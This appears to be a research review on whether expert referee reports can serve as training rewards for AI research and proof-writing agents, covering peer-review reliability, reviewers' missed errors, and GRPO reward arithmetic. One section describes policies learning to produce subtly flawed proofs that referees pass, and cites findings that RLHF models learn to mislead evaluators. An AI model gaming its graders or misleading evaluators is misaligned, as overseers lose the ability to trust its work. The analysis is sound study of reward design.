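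Africa questioned the importance of the personality paper. He could not see what problem it solved, since its main result was more or less that changing the weights worked no better than a comparable existing technique. He did find one unexpected result significant, which was that a model could pick up the style of a badly behaved model without behaving badly.

The two agents had little trouble carrying out the work. They debugged GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They went wrong in choosing what to do. Each dropped its most ambitious aim within about ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

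The agents could also use AI reviewers throughout. Across fifteen rounds of revision, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviews were more useful mainly because they made clear which faults were fatal. A developer who turned each review into an unweighted list of faults would lose that information. The AI reviewer's refusals to recommend acceptance are weak evidence of good judgment, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

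Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to see whether their choice of model or harness explained the failure. This agent found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again produced underpowered experiments and no novel contribution. The run supports the diagnosis of the agents' weaknesses, but it adds no evidence about expert review because the team reports no grade for it from the original authors.

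Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put that comment in a review. A policy trained on such reviews might learn to reproduce the reviewer's solution even when another would work. Still, most of the recorded objections are specific enough for another specialist to check.

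### How scores changed once experts ran the experiments

Plans are much quicker to produce and review than finished papers, which makes them attractive for training. The best evidence on whether experts can judge them comes from two linked studies in natural language processing (NLP). *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 NLP researchers to write ideas or to review human and AI ideas blind. The reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. The paper acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed having researchers carry out the ideas to test the ratings.

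In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study to 43 researchers to carry out. Of these, 19 received a human idea and 24 received an idea from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, spending an average of 52.5 minutes on each. They saw the paper and the code but not the source of the idea.

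| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas: plan | Human ideas: executed | AI ideas: plan | AI ideas: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as plans, but lower on all four after execution. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

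Reviewers of the plans often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a paper worthy of any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, almost all reviewers took them into account. They also noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the plans had almost entirely overlooked, including missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements. Some of these weaknesses were presumably already visible in the plans.

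Reviewers had also given a few AI plans credit for work that researchers didn't carry out. One plan proposed that native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the plan replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI ideas and in none of the human ones. But the main findings hold without those six, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the drop.

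The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether someone has already had the idea. Stricter reviewers probably don't explain it, since the human ideas' novelty scores barely moved. Perhaps the AI plans sounded more original before someone filled in the details, or disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else.

The most worrying result for a developer who wants to reward plans is that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Reinforcement learning on the earlier scores would favour plans that excite reviewers, with little assurance that those plans work better. It would also reward a policy for proposing an expensive human study, because reviewers would score the plan before anyone had to pay for the study.

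Getting a reward from a project's results is far more expensive than getting one from a review. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours to carry out and about 160 hours to review. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, labour for an average project cost about $2,660, while a review cost $50. AI agents could make execution cheaper, and those in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were able to do the engineering. But an agent that runs small, unrepresentative experiments could make a good plan look bad. Si and colleagues suggest instead training a model on the outcomes of past research to predict how well an idea will work, and using its predictions as a reward.

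These findings may not carry over to work such as drug trials or large training runs, because all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models and were chosen so that one person could test them in three months. Even so, expert reviews of plans are probably safest to use as a reward when they judge qualities that don't depend on the results, such as whether the plan compares fairly with earlier methods or whether the team can afford the study. The reviewers seldom raised these points unprompted, so a developer would do well to include them in a rubric.

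### When AI reviewers choose what experts read

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, combined AI and human reviewers roughly as a training run might. AI systems were the main authors, with people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and discarded 62 incomplete ones. Three language models then graded the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48 after considering both the AI and human reviews.

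The conference therefore accepted 19% of complete submissions, similar to the rate at a selective conference. But no human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so any good work that the language models undervalued went unnoticed. The accepted papers were also not all the work of AI alone. Submissions whose authors reported at least 95% AI contribution at every stage made up 23.3% of the total but only 14.9% of those accepted.

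How closely AI scores matched human scores depended heavily on the model. On the 79 papers that experts also graded, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73, which is more than half the width of the scale. Gemini's review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results. Only one expert graded each paper, so these differences include the expert's errors as well as the models'.

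AI reviewers did better with faults that a careful reader can find in the text. They pointed out an abstract that contradicted the paper's results and a statistic that differed between the text and a table. A separate automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. Human reviewers found some papers technically correct but uncreative. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI-written reviews likewise concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

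Some of the newest systems have AI reviews but no reported verdicts from human referees. In *ScientistTwo* (September 2026), Nam, Yoon and colleagues present a Google system that they say beat the best published human results on 86 of 107 research problems. Two AI reviewers gave its papers higher average scores than accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had also recommended acceptance for early drafts in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. An audit of ScientistTwo's papers is better evidence of their validity than the AI reviewers' scores. Nam and colleagues report that the audit reran the code to confirm the numbers, checked that every cited work exists, and compared the written method with the implementation. It would probably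 have caught the mismatch between text and code in the Sakana paper, but it doesn't establish whether a result is new or important.

An experiment on the preprint platform alphaXiv shows a similar division. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies between August and November 2026. One laboratory started a journal whose agent reviewers reran experiments from the attached code and data and found errors that were not visible in the manuscripts. In a blind comparison of 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, two AI judges scored the agents' papers higher on experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower on novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance (7.04 against 7.34). People still had to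 go through the publications themselves to decide which results deserved attention.

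## How reliable is an expert's verdict, and does it stay reliable during training?

So far, a specialist's verdict has mostly served as the standard for judging a proof, a research plan or an AI reviewer. But a second specialist might grade the same work differently, and both might miss the same error. A developer can tolerate a lot of random disagreement, because it raises the reward about as often as it lowers it, so much of it cancels out over many reviews. Errors that most specialists would make don't cancel out, and a policy can learn to cause more of them.

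### How often would a second panel decide differently?

The NeurIPS conference has twice had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers independently. In 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent 166 submissions to two committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that only one committee accepted 203 of those papers, or 23%, while both accepted 99 and neither accepted 580.

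These rates look low partly because the committees rejected most papers. Each accepted about 22.7%. If they had chosen papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of them, or 35%, so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than chance. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. A policy rewarded for each acceptance would therefore have earned about half its rewards for papers that another committee would have rejected.

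The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for the talks and short presentations given to a conference's best work, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A developer who reinforced only the outputs with the highest grade would be relying on the judgments that reviewers are least likely to repeat.

Many of the split decisions were close calls. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend a decision, had noted which papers could go either way, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if such papers don't count as splits. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs described the paper as borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. More worryingly, some splits occurred because one committee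 had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. This matters for a developer who plans to train only on outputs where referees agree, because three or four referees can agree by luck.

Reviewing doesn't seem to have become much more or less consistent since then. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public ICLR scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed in each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimates are between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. They are probably a little low, because when Huang assumed four reviewers per committee, the same method predicted less disagreement than NeurIPS measured in 2021.

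### How much do extra reports help?

Research on peer review usually measures agreement between reviewers as reliability, r, which is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same work. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if their scores are unrelated. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34 (95% confidence interval about 0.28 to 0.40). A second pooling method, which gives large studies more weight, produced 0.23. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues consider reports of high agreement less credible.

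Extra reviewers help because their personal errors partly cancel. Suppose that each score is the quality of the work plus an independent error, and that quality has variance r and the error has variance 1 − r, so that the total is 1. Averaging k scores leaves the quality unchanged but reduces the error variance to (1 − r)/k. Quality then accounts for r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variation in the average. Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of k averaged reviews:

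k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.34 and three reviewers, this is 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61.

| Reviewers per output | Reliability if r = 0.23 | Reliability if r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The NeurIPS data provide a rough check. Before any discussion, the two committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at 0.575. Huang finds that papers that year usually had four reviewers. Solving the formula for r with k = 4 gives a reliability of about 0.25 for one reviewer, within the range Bornmann and colleagues found in journals.

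The second and third reports raise reliability most, and each later report adds less. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 from r = 0.34 takes 18 reviewers. Greiffenhagen reports that reviewing a mathematics paper takes eight to ten hours, so 18 reviews of one proof would take at least 144 hours, and some proofs have fewer than 18 people who could review them. A developer who is training a proxy grader may do better to buy one report on each of many outputs, since random errors also average out across the training set. Buying more reports per output is worthwhile when each individual verdict has to be right, for example in a test set.

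However, the formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. A shared weakness, such as a liking for confident prose, makes their scores agree and so counts towards r. Suppose, for illustration, that quality contributes 0.25 of the variance in scores, the shared liking 0.09 and individual error 0.66. Two reviewers' scores would then have a correlation of 0.34. Averaging very many reviewers would bring the measured reliability close to 1, but quality would explain only 0.25/0.34, or 74%, of the variation in the average. The rest would come from the liking for confident prose, which a policy could easily satisfy.

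Cortes and Lawrence attribute half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between those scores and the papers' later citation counts. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, but this finding suggests that a more repeatable score would not necessarily be better.

### Does this apply to proofs and research plans?

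These figures probably understate how well specialists agree about proofs. Besides correctness, conference and journal verdicts reflect importance, novelty and taste, about which reasonable people differ. In a survey linked to the 2021 experiment, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better. The First Proof referees, who gave correctness the greatest weight, disagreed in only one of 39 cases over whether a solution should pass.

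Mathematicians don't always agree on correctness either. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that the disagreement came partly from different standards for how much a proof may leave out, and not only from some mathematicians missing the problem. In training, the choice of referees would then partly determine which gaps a policy can leave in its proofs.

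Grant proposals are the closest comparison for research plans, and the reliability of their reviews is low. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 in the sciences and about 0.23 in medical research. It also cites a figure of 0.80, but from a study that modelled a more complicated process in which the ratings were not independent.

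Choosing reviewers carefully may do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders to see whether agreement was related to the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, or the depth of the review. Several factors had statistically significant associations with agreement, but most of the effects were small. Few of these reviews can have involved the close reading that a proof needs, so the result is weak evidence on whether a specialist in exactly the right subfield is a better judge of a lemma.

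### How many errors do reviewers miss?

Researchers have tested what reviewers overlook by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported. In a 1998 study by Fiona Godlee and colleagues, reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found on average two of the eight weaknesses in a paper's design and analysis. Only 10% of the reviewers found four or more, and 16% found none, according to Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*.

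A later trial at the *BMJ* gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers in turn to 607 reviewers, some of whom received training in between. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend it. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall.

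If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, as with the first paper in the later trial, three independent reviewers would together find about 64% of the errors. In practice, some errors are much harder to find than others, so extra reviewers mostly find the obvious ones again. If each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of seeing an obvious error and a 10% chance of seeing a subtle one, all three will miss the obvious error only 6% of the time but the subtle one 73% of the time.

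A mathematician paid to spend ten hours on one proof may well do better than these unpaid medical reviewers. The studies also count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found two fatal problems has little reason to keep looking. Stopping early hardly matters for a proof, since one fatal error is enough to reject it, but it matters more if the developer wants to use the report to train a proxy grader on everything that is wrong.

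Reviewers also report faults that aren't there. For *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to check 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR submissions. They counted a criticism as misinformed if it was wrong or rested on a false premise about the paper, and a question as misinformed if the paper already answered it. They found that 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. A proxy grader trained on such comments would learn some false objections as well as real ones. A policy trained with that grader might then add unnecessary explanations or avoid a sound method.

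Expert errors can also get into verifiable rewards. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote for automatic marking. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI announced corrections after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a developer used an incorrect answer from such a benchmark to determine rewards in training, the marking program would penalise every correct answer to that problem.

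### What happens when a policy trains on its referees' mistakes

All of these studies measured reviewers on a fixed set of papers, or on papers by people who weren't trying out thousands of variations to see which ones passed. Reinforcement learning changes the work that reviewers see. An example with invented numbers shows why a referee's accuracy before training may be a poor predictor of their accuracy afterwards.

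Suppose a policy writes 100 proofs, of which 30 are correct. Referees pass 95% of the correct proofs and 20% of the flawed ones, and each pass earns a reward of 1. About a third of the passed proofs are wrong. If training raises the pass rate of flawed proofs to 40% and changes nothing else, about half of the passed proofs will be wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs written | 30 | 30 |
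| Correct proofs passed | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Flawed proofs passed | 14 | 28 |
| Total passed | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Share of passed proofs that are wrong | 33% | 50% |

The average reward rises from 0.425 to 0.565, but the policy writes no more correct proofs than before, and half of the passed proofs are now wrong. The developer can't tell this from the reward, because the average would be the same if the policy had improved to about 49 correct proofs out of 100 and the referees still passed 20% of flawed proofs.

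This can happen even if the referees remain just as careful and the policy has no intention to deceive. Suppose half of the 70 flawed proofs contain an obvious error, which referees always catch, and half contain a subtle one, which they miss 40% of the time. That gives the original pass rate of 20%. Among flawed proofs, only those with subtle errors earn reward, so the algorithm makes them more common. Once every flawed proof has a subtle error, the pass rate is 40%, although the referees are as good at spotting each type of error as they were at the start.

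With the same numbers, replacing an obviously flawed proof with a correct one raises the expected reward by 0.95, while replacing it with a subtly flawed one raises it by 0.40. If the policy can find correct proofs, training should mostly favour them. On a problem it can't solve, only the smaller gain is available. Expert review is therefore least safe as a reward on the hardest problems, where developers most need it.

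This failure also differs from over-optimisation of a proxy grader. A fresh expert review can reveal that a proxy grader has been giving high scores to bad proofs, but not if the expert makes the same mistake.

There is some evidence that ordinary evaluators' verdicts become less reliable during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after RLHF, time-limited evaluators approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points in question answering and 18 in programming. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for specialists with a referee's knowledge and time.

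In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested more directly how unreliable judgements affect training, using small language models in place of fallible people. They first trained a larger model on a small model's imperfect answers to school mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions. The larger model outperformed the small one but copied some of its errors. They then had the small model choose one answer from each pair the larger model produced, and trained the larger model on those choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model.

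With the unreliable choices, this second stage brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge on the mathematics problems with one that compared answers with the known solution, the same method improved the model. The difference seems to come from how far training can safely move the model from its starting point. DPO penalizes such movement, but the model learned the judge's mistakes when the penalty was weak and couldn't change enough to correct its own mistakes when it was strong.

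Ye and colleagues also used the unreliable judgements to decide when to replace one of the original imperfect answers with the larger model's alternative, and then trained a new model on the improved set. This worked better than DPO on several tasks, and also on general instructions when people working under time limits supplied the answers and comparisons. None of these judges was an expert, and the models are small and old by current standards. But the experiment supports the concern that a judge can be right more often than not and still be a poor source of reward.

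### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The obvious remedy is to use several independent reports, and there is strong evidence that this reduces random disagreement. How well it protects against subtle errors depends on whether referees miss different ones. Suppose that in the example a proof passes only if two referees approve it. If they err independently, 16% of the subtly flawed proofs pass instead of 40%, and after training 29% of the passed proofs are wrong instead of half. If both referees overlook the same errors, the figures stay at 40% and half. Choosing referees who approach the subject differently might make their errors more independent, but the studies of disagreement don't show how much.

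It also matters how a developer combines the reports. Averaging is reasonable when referees differ over how interesting a result is, but it makes little sense when two referees approve a proof and a third identifies a false lemma. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs used a better rule, accepting a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws. In two more cases the committees disagreed over whether the flaw was fatal, and settled it by agreeing on conditions for acceptance. In training, someone would similarly have to confirm each alleged error, because Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that a fair number of objections are mistaken.

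Giving referees more time should help, if only because many never check the details. The 2021 NeurIPS review form let reviewers say they were "fairly confident" in an assessment without having carefully checked the mathematics. But none of the planted-error studies varied reviewers' time, so they can't show how many more errors a referee would find in ten hours than in two.

Schroter and colleagues found that training improved reviewers' performance only slightly, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that the gains did not last beyond six months. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may help reviewers detect slightly more errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check papers against a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

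A short instruction had a larger effect on AI reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 ICLR submissions to two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. With an ordinary prompt, they detected 12.1% of the verified errors. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the work raised this to 22.2%. When the models saw a paper's figures as well as its text, they gave higher scores but detected fewer errors. Newer models may do much better, and the result doesn't show that the same sentence would change how an expert reads. But it suggests that asking for a review can produce different work from asking for a check, so a developer should probably ask for the check explicitly.

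The evidence is mixed on whether discussion among reviewers resolves their disagreements. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10% after authors replied, and another from a language-processing conference in which reviewers moved their scores towards those of their colleagues. If reviewers were converging on the right answer, separate committees reviewing the same papers should also have moved closer together. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before the authors' responses and the discussion to 0.586 afterwards. Reviewers may therefore have been adjusting to the other members of their own committee.

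The convergence doesn't seem to come from one person dominating the discussion. In a large randomised trial that Huang also describes, there was no evidence that the reviewer who opened the discussion had a disproportionate influence on the outcome. Discussion can still help when one referee has found a specific error that the others can check. To keep that benefit without losing independence, a developer could record each referee's verdict before the discussion and keep it separate from the later verdict.

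Reviewing the reviews would catch some false objections, but it is slow. The 15 students who worked with Ryu and colleagues spent 244 hours checking the reviews of 40 papers, or about six hours per paper. Three students checked each point independently, and they often disagreed, partly because many criticisms contained both true and false premises. The groups' median Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.489 even after a second look at the most disputed cases.

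Ryu and colleagues also tried to automate the job with eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models agreed only moderately with the students. Most had an F1 score between 0.4 and 0.5 at identifying misinformed points, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Breaking each argument into its separate premises helped considerably, raising GPT-5's F1 score on arguments from 0.22 to 0.48. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 read the authors' replies raised its overall score from 0.45 to 0.50. In training, the equivalent would be letting the policy answer its referee, but that would also reward the policy for talking the referee out of a valid objection.

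Another option is to give reviewers feedback before they finalise a report. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a trial at ICLR that offered AI-generated feedback to the writers of randomly selected reviews. When writers revised their reviews in response, the revised reviews were longer, and blinded raters judged them to be better. The trial assessed the quality of the written reviews, so it doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate.

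None of these studies measured whether a remedy keeps working while a policy trains against the reviewers. A developer could test this by adapting the planted-error method. Throughout the run, the developer would include some proofs with known errors and some known to be correct among those sent to referees, then compare pass rates to see whether the referees could still tell the two groups apart. The developer would need to update the planted errors regularly with mistakes from the policy's recent work, because referees might keep catching the old kinds while missing the new ones. Finding those new mistakes would require a check more reliable than an ordinary referee report, such as a much longer review or, where possible, a formal proof.

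## How does a referee report become a training reward?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise a number, while a referee's report is a page or more of text. A developer has to decide how to get from one to the other, and the choice determines which of the referee's findings can affect training at all. Take the ten-page proof with the false lemma on page four, and suppose that a referee writes this invented report:

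> The reduction on pages 1–3 is correct. Lemma 2 on page 4 is false. Each function in the family has its own bound, but this doesn't guarantee a common bound, as the constant functions 1, 2, 3, … show. Pages 5–10 use the common bound throughout, so the theorem remains unproved. The strategy might still work with bounds that depend on the function, but adapting it would take substantial work. The paper should also credit earlier authors for the reduction. I recommend major revisions.

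The table lists five ways to convert it, in order of how much of the report they keep.

| Conversion | Input | Reward for this proof | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Major revisions" | 1 on a scale from 0 to 3 | All the reasons |
| Ranking | The proof's place among other proofs of the theorem | More than the proofs it beats | Whether any of them is correct |
| Step marks | The steps that the referee calls right or wrong | Positive for pages 1–3, negative for Lemma 2 | Why the lemma fails and whether a repair is possible |
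| Rubric | The referee's points, rewritten as criteria | 2 points out of 7 | Merits and faults that no criterion covers |
| Proxy grader | The full text of many reports | A score from a model that imitates referees | Whatever the grader fails to learn |

### The verdict as a number

The simplest conversion gives each verdict a number, say 3 for accept, 2 for minor revisions, 1 for major revisions and 0 for reject. A common algorithm for training on such numbers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of its group. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, as in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026):

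advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy wrote four proofs of the theorem, and proof B is the one with the false lemma. Their rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.83.

| Proof | Verdict | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage | Advantage if a pass earns 1 and anything else 0 |
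|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor revisions | 2 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| B | Major revisions | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| C | Reject | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| D | Reject | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

On the four-grade scale, proof B scores above its group's average and so has a positive advantage. Training therefore makes its false lemma slightly more likely, even though the referee found the error. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. If the developer rewards only passes, proof B has a negative advantage and gets the same reward as a hopeless attempt, despite the correct reduction on its first three pages. Multiplying every reward by ten would change nothing, because the division cancels it. The spacing between grades matters, but a referee's report doesn't specify whether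 major revisions should get a third of the reward for acceptance or a tenth.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a passing output is √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ outputs in the group fail and n⁺ pass. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to show how heavily a rare success counts. One pass among four outputs gets an advantage of 1.73, and one among sixteen gets 3.87. A flawed proof that a referee passes by mistake gets the same advantage as a correct one would. Suppose the policy writes sixteen proofs of a theorem it can't prove, and referees pass 20% of flawed proofs, as in the earlier invented example. About three wrong proofs would pass, each with an advantage of about 2. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this for stability, which reduces the advantage of a single pass among sixteen to 0.94.

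### When referees reject every proof

If referees reject all four proofs, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the policy, however the developer scales the rewards. This would have happened with the four rejected solutions to Problem 4 in First Proof if they had come from one policy, and training would not have rewarded the real progress in ProofCouncil's attempt.

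Groups in which every output fails are common on hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of outputs and each passes independently with probability p. With a 1% chance of passing and eight proofs per group, that is 92%. At ten hours per review, the developer would pay for 80 hours of a specialist's time, and about nine times out of ten the verdicts would provide no training signal. A group in which every proof passes is just as uninformative, but this is less of a concern because expert review is meant for problems at the edge of the policy's ability.

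*Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the problems that a policy almost never solves the "dead zone". On its hard mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with sixteen attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct output and the model's performance at many points during training. This doesn't prove that the missing signal held the model back, because a weaker model would also fail on more problems.

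*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several proposed fixes. One, DAPO, draws new outputs to replace groups with identical rewards. Another, GRESO, skips prompts it predicts will be uninformative. Drawing new outputs adds little work when a program checks the answers, but here referees would have to read more proofs. Skipping prompts saves the referees' time, but it leaves out the problems the developer hired them for.

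The text of a report can still be useful when all the verdicts are the same. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a task that a model failed eight times out of eight. Four attempts reached the length limit without running any code, a fifth reached it after one failed call, and the other three settled on a program with the same kind of design error. The eight identical zeros give GRPO no training signal. The paper's method gives a teacher model an account of what the failures exposed and trains the policy to follow the teacher. That account comes from an AI's own attempts, but a referee's explanation of why Lemma 2 is false could presumably serve the same purpose.

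### Rankings and marks on single steps

Asking a referee to rank the proofs also keeps them from all getting the same reward. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, each proof's reward could be the share of the others that it beats: 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The proofs would get these rewards even if all four were wrong, so the training signal would then come from reinforcing the least bad one.

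A reward model trained on rankings also can't learn the score at which a proof becomes acceptable. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as ordinary RLHF, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score therefore doesn't change the predicted preferences. Ranking is also harder to divide among referees. If each proof takes ten hours to check, four specialists can grade four proofs in parallel, but one specialist needs 40 hours to rank all four directly.

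An AI grader can make far more comparisons than a human referee. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RLLM, in which a language model writes out its reasoning about an output before giving the reward. When the model compares outputs in pairs, it judges each pair in both orders, because its preference can depend on which output comes first. Comparing every pair among eight outputs therefore takes 56 judgements, while comparing one randomly chosen output with each of the other seven takes 14.

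Marking each step separately preserves the location of an error. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, from process reward models, which estimate whether each step is correct. A developer can multiply the step marks by a chosen weight and add them to the reward for the final result. For proof B, a single training update could then make the reduction more likely and the lemma less likely.

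The marks are hard to combine. Suppose proof B has 40 steps, and each correct one earns 1 while the false lemma earns −1. The total is 38 out of 40, even though the proof fails. The policy could also raise its total by adding trivial steps. Using the lowest mark instead of the sum prevents both problems but gives no credit for the good steps. The developer also needs a rule for pages 5–10, where every line follows from the lemma but is useless without it. Expert referees rarely read line by line, so an ordinary report would leave most steps unmarked.

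### A rubric drawn from the report

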